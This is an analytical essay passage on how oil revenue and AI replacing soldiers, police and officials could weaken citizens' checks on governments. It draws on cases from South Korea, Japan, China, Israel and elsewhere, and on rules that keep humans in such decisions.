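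Oil discoveries are partly a matter of luck, which helps researchers test whether oil itself makes countries less democratic. Kevin Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend would suggest. Few countries have found that much. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* that oil helps dictators mainly against rival dictators, by paying for a stronger military, and has less effect on whether democracy replaces them.

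Oil money can also weaken accountability in places that hold free elections. Brazil shares out offshore oil royalties partly by drawing lines from the coast out to sea, so some towns receive a windfall because of their location. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found that these towns reported much higher spending but that housing, schools and household incomes improved little, so voters had not stopped the money from disappearing.

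Paying taxes may make people watch their government more closely. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia. Those who thought of the local budget as their own taxes were more willing to monitor the government and act against it than those who thought of it as a windfall. But people in the windfall group cared just as much about misuse when they had better information on how the government spent the money. Publishing accounts could therefore restore some of the public scrutiny that a government loses when it stops taxing wages.

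Oil revenue is a reasonable guide to one part of the implicit check, a government's need for taxpayers. If the findings since 1980 apply to AI, the danger is greatest in countries where the government owns or closely controls the AI companies. In a country that rents its AI from abroad, most of the profit would go to foreign owners, as it did in oil producers before nationalisation, so its rulers would gain less independence from their people. The evidence also suggests that AI revenue would do more to keep autocrats in power than to overturn established democracies.

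The Gulf monarchies are a closer model for the loss of workers' leverage, because the state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor much of their labour. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work in private firms. Citizens receive public jobs and generous benefits but have little say over who governs. So people can live very well without political power even when the state hardly needs their labour, at least if there are few of them and plenty of money. But Italy or Japan would have to share its AI revenue among tens of millions of people.

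## AI in armies, police forces and public offices

A ruler with oil money can do without taxpayers, but still needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders. Their reluctance mattered in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, some commanders did not follow orders to drag politicians out of the chamber, and within hours the Assembly voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the quick vote to protesters and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

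The South Korean and Japanese armed forces are running short of recruits and testing machines to do some of their work, so ageing does bring AI into the military there. But the machines tested so far steer ships and look for mines, which has little to do with controlling a country's own citizens. Chinese police bought AI mainly in response to unrest, and some countries with young populations have gone further with military AI than South Korea or Japan.

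### South Korea's supply of conscripts

South Korea's military shrank from about 690,000 troops in the early 2000s to 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to a defence ministry report to a member of parliament that Reuters covered in August 2025. The ministry considered the 2025 figure 50,000 too low. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of 20-year-old men fell by 30%, to about 230,000.

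Birth rates limit a conscript army more directly than they limit a private employer:

$$\text{conscripts} = \text{men turning 20 each year} \times \text{share who serve} \times \text{years of service}$$

If nine in ten of those 230,000 men serve for 18 months, South Korea has about 310,000 conscripts at any time. Only about 118,000 boys were born there in 2023. If the same share of them serve for the same length of time, the country would have about 160,000 conscripts at any time in the 2040s.

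Government decisions also reduced the size of the forces. A 2018 reform plan set a target of 500,000 troops by 2022 and cut army service from 21 months to 18. Returning to two years of service would raise the figure for the 2040s from 160,000 to about 210,000, and conscripting women would raise it much further. Either change would probably lose a government votes, whereas robot sailors place no demands on people of military age. The political appeal of machines may therefore matter as much as the shortage.

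### A robot helmsman and an AI staff officer

In July 2026 the South Korean navy tested PIBOT, a humanoid robot, as a helmsman in a ship simulator on land. An officer called out a course, and the robot repeated the order, turned the wheel and reported back. It used a large language model to understand speech. Lee (2026) reports in *Faced with shrinking population, Korea's Navy tests humanoid helmsman* that the trial included narrow waterways, rough seas at night and severe weather. The robot carried out its orders in all the simulated conditions, according to *韩国海军首次测试人形机器人舵手* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The navy plans to test it next on moored ships, then at sea.

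The navy links the project to falling troop numbers, and says robots could take over routine duties to ease the load on its crews. Ships have had autopilots for a century, but a humanoid has the advantage that it could use an existing ship's controls without a refit. Testing in a simulator gives little evidence of how it would cope with salt water, vibration or a fire on the bridge.

A sailor who thinks an order is unlawful can refuse to steer towards a fishing boat. If a navy replaces helmsmen, gunners and engineers with AI and keeps officers in command, people will still make the decisions, but far fewer of them will be able to stop an order by refusing to carry it out.

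In a mine-clearing trial in Busan, by contrast, the software influenced the decisions. An "AI staff officer" analysed the weather and currents and guided both the human commander of a minesweeper and unmanned vessels. The human crew and the unmanned vessels then set up search zones based on its report. IANS's *South Korean Navy conducts 1st undersea mine-sweeping trial using 'AI officer'* (2026) notes that the unmanned surface vessels could not yet clear mines and only simulated doing so. A commander can presumably overrule the software, but may seldom do so if its advice is usually good.

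Other plans are at an early stage. The navy first tested an attack drone at sea on 25 August, and it crashed into the water just after take-off (Seoul Shinmun, *해군 자폭드론 첫 전투 실험… 뜨자마자 추락*, 2026). *Robots first, soldiers follow* (Hwang, 2026) describes the army's idea of a battle in 2040, in which drones and robots find threats and enter dangerous areas before soldiers do. In 2025 the defence minister proposed training conscripts in general to fly drones. The army's idea and the minister's proposal both keep soldiers and give them better equipment, which fits Cosgrove and colleagues' expectation that armies will still need people on the ground.

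### Japan's unfilled ranks

Japan has no conscription, so its Self-Defense Forces compete with every other employer for a shrinking number of young people. The number of Japanese aged 18 to 26 has fallen by about 40% since 1994. In the year to March 2024 the forces recruited just under 10,000 people, about half their target. A year later they had about 220,000 members, or 89% of their authorised strength.

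The defence ministry has responded partly as a private employer would. It raised the maximum age for ordinary recruits from 26 to 32 in 2018 and has since improved pay and living conditions. It also buys equipment that needs fewer people. The new Mogami-class frigates have crews of about 90, roughly half the size of those on older destroyers. The 2026 budget included about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a coastal defence system of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines.

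Japan's government cites the shortage of recruits as a reason for these purchases, which is plausible. But China's growing navy and the success of cheap drones in Ukraine would be good reasons to make them even if Japan had plenty of recruits. South Korea also has a reason unrelated to recruitment, since it faces a North Korean army of more than a million.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

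The best evidence on AI and political control comes from research on the Chinese police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identified 7,837 firms that made facial-recognition AI and about 28,000 contracts between these firms and police or other security bodies. It also used news reports to count 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as a threat to boycott.

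Local security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it more than anticipating it.

An economic slump might cause unrest and also change what a government buys. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather as an instrumental variable. On days with unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affected whether a particular prefecture had unrest too. The unrest predicted from weather led to a larger increase in purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

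It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police bought most of it where unrest was already likely. The study deals with this by asking whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more AI:

$$\text{unrest} = \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2\,\text{weather} + \beta_3\,(\text{weather} \times \text{AI}) + \text{controls}$$

Unrest, favourable weather and police AI are all measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.92. The estimate of β₃ is −0.23, so in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half, but cameras without the AI made no difference.

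AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, so the result does not simply reflect well-run places buying more technology. But local governments chose how much police AI to buy, and those that bought the most may have tightened control in other ways too. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, or at 5% with some extra adjustments. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

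### What happened to police jobs

Police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues suggest that facial recognition replaced some patrol work but that people still had to analyse the results.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the fourth link, from substitution to weaker checks. The same purchases reduced both unrest and the hiring of officers who would have had to face a crowd. However, the study measured new hires, not the size of the whole force, and has no data on whether officers refused orders.

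The study also does not suggest that a shortage of workers started the process. It adjusts for population and government revenue but does not examine age. The Chinese state generally has no trouble finding staff. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the national civil-service exam for 2026, for some 38,000 posts. Police forces there can replace patrol officers with software even though people want the jobs.

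Conscripts used to make up much of South Korea's riot police. The government phased them out by 2023, largely because the armed forces needed the men, and recruited professional officers to make up the shortage. An ageing country can evidently keep people in a politically sensitive job if it chooses to pay for them.

### Surveillance since the Chinese study

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* stop in 2019, so the systems they cover did little more than match faces. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 follow-up, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. The technology can therefore spread to governments that could not develop it, whatever the age of their populations.

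Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded about 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. There might have been even more without AI, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that economic grievances can outweigh AI's effect on protest.

Newer AI could also replace the desk officers. Language models can summarise reports and search messages, which is much of what an analyst does. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) examines whether a general chatbot can help with tasks such as mapping a person's social contacts. The analysis of police hiring has not yet been repeated for these systems, so any further loss of police jobs is a prediction.

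### Japanese town halls with fewer staff

Japan has planned openly for a smaller civil service. In 2018 a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs recommended that local governments use AI and other automation so that by 2040 they could do their work with half their usual staff. The group expected a shortage of young workers, and local governments have since had more trouble recruiting, especially engineers.

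Staff numbers have not fallen so far. Local governments employed about 2.74 million people in 2018 and 2.81 million in 2024. The large cuts came earlier, after a peak of 3.28 million in 1994, because governments were trying to save money and merging small towns, not because of AI.

Japanese officials now use AI mostly for paperwork. By the end of 2024, nearly 90% of prefectures and about 30% of ordinary municipalities had introduced generative AI, mainly to draft texts, summarise meetings and suggest ideas. In 2025 the national Digital Agency gave its staff an AI system called Gennai, which can also search laws and past answers to parliament. The agency planned to extend it to more than 100,000 officials in other ministries during 2026.

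A few systems do more than paperwork. The city of Saitama tested software that assigns about 8,000 children to nurseries in seconds, a job that took its staff about 1,500 hours. The city's rules determine which families have priority, so the software would take little discretion away from officials. Japan has been more cautious where a mistake could do serious harm. Its children's agency spent about 1 billion yen on AI to advise whether an abused child should go into temporary care, but shelved the system in 2025 after staff found serious errors in about 60 of 100 test cases.

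In Japan, AI is therefore mostly taking over officials' paperwork rather than replacing them, and they can still object to a decision. This could change as they retire. A town that cannot replace a retiring benefits officer may let software decide the simple cases, then the harder ones. An official who reads only an AI summary of a case may also miss a detail that would have made them object.

Other countries have already replaced officials' judgement with software, for reasons unrelated to ageing. The Swedish town of Trelleborg automated many decisions on welfare payments and cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3. When another municipality, Kungsbacka, prepared to adopt the same model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers left. Australia automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments to save money, and staff did far less checking. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed money from more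 than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019. Some staff warned that the debts were wrong, but the software kept issuing them. These staff could not stop the work by refusing to do it, as the caseworkers in Kungsbacka could.

### Countries with young populations

If ageing were the main reason for using AI in these roles, countries with young populations should use less of it. The table compares six countries, with approximate old-age dependency ratios based on UN estimates. The reasons in the last column are judgements based on each country's circumstances.

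| Country | People aged 65+ per 100 aged 15–64 | Military or police AI | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 50 | Unmanned coastal defence, planned | Too few recruits, and China |
| South Korea | 30–35 | Robot helmsman and AI staff officer, on trial | Too few conscripts, and North Korea |
| China | 20–25 | Facial recognition, in wide use by police | Unrest |
| Israel | 20–25 | Software that suggests targets, and facial recognition | War, and control of Palestinian territory |
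| Turkey | about 15 | Armed drones, some able to find targets themselves | War with Kurdish militants, and exports |
| India | 10–15 | Facial recognition, including at protests | Policing and crowd control |

Israel has used AI in war far more than Japan or South Korea. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed this account and said analysts had to verify each target independently. If the magazine is right, a human made each decision but had little opportunity to object. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* also cites reports that the army uses facial recognition at checkpoints and on drone footage.

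Soldiers can be scarce even in a young country. Israel has a high birth rate, but its army was short of about 12,000 soldiers in 2025 because of a long war and because most ultra-Orthodox men do not serve. Replacing soldiers with drones may remove a check on government, because soldiers can refuse to serve. In March 2023, Israeli reservists, including air force pilots, threatened to stop reporting for duty over a plan to weaken the courts. The prime minister paused the plan after pressure from the reservists, mass protests and a general strike.

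Younger countries have been among the leading suppliers of armed drones, whereas factory robots mostly came from ageing countries. Turkey, for example, has one of the largest armies in NATO and many young men to conscript. It developed its own armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any, and now exports them widely. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya could attack targets without a data link to an operator, though their manufacturer said a person always chose the target.

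*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) reports that Indian police were beginning to use facial recognition systematically for surveillance and investigation. More recently, they have sent vans with 360-degree cameras to demonstrations to compare faces in the crowd with police databases, according to the *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* of the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. Two court cases seek to have this declared unconstitutional. Police in the United States also use technology to watch protesters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, identified 19 agencies that ran surveillance searches linked to the "No Kings" protests of 2025.

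Ukraine is better evidence that scarcity matters. Its army is severely short of infantry and uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024 a brigade near Kharkiv attacked Russian positions with only drones and robots. The shortage comes mainly from the war, but low birth rates since the 1990s make it worse. In 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation only to 25, partly to protect its small generation of young adults.

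These cases suggest that rivalry and a wish for control are enough to bring AI into armies and police forces. Ageing seems to affect which jobs AI is given and how governments justify using it. South Korea would probably buy attack drones whatever its birth rate, but it has much more reason than Turkey to want robots to steer its ships. These conclusions rest on a few well-known cases, and nobody has tested them with data on military AI across many countries.

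### Rules that keep people in these jobs

Most rules on military AI require human involvement in a decision but do not set a minimum number of people. The US defence department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require someone to approve each strike. Japan's defence ministry adopted guidelines in 2025 that rule out developing lethal weapons that work without human involvement. When the UN General Assembly called in December 2023 for urgent action on autonomous weapons, Japan and South Korea voted in favour, India voted against, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. A shortage of soldiers has evidently not made Japan and South Korea, both ageing democracies, more hostile to limits on these weapons.

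The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They appeared to go further in November 2026, when President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. After the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the trip, Bessent had said the two countries would also share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

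Neither the US nor China has explained how their commitment to keep humans in charge of military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent described the commitment in a CNBC interview after returning from Shenzhen. At the talks, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September the two countries had agreed on a more practical step, a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

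Even a strict version of the agreement would do little to preserve the refusal threshold, because one person giving an order counts as human involvement. A president could send drones to surround a parliament without violating it. In Seoul in 2024, hundreds of soldiers had to cooperate to carry out the same order. The agreement also concerns military operations between states and does not mention police.

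The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of AI but exempts military and national-security uses. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, two people will normally have to confirm a facial-recognition match before anyone acts on it.

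EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine, but national laws can allow exceptions. In Germany, a public authority can fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Software can therefore settle a simple tax return on its own, but an official must decide any case that calls for judgement. This rule protects the posts where an official's objection matters most, as long as parliament keeps it and offices can fill those posts.
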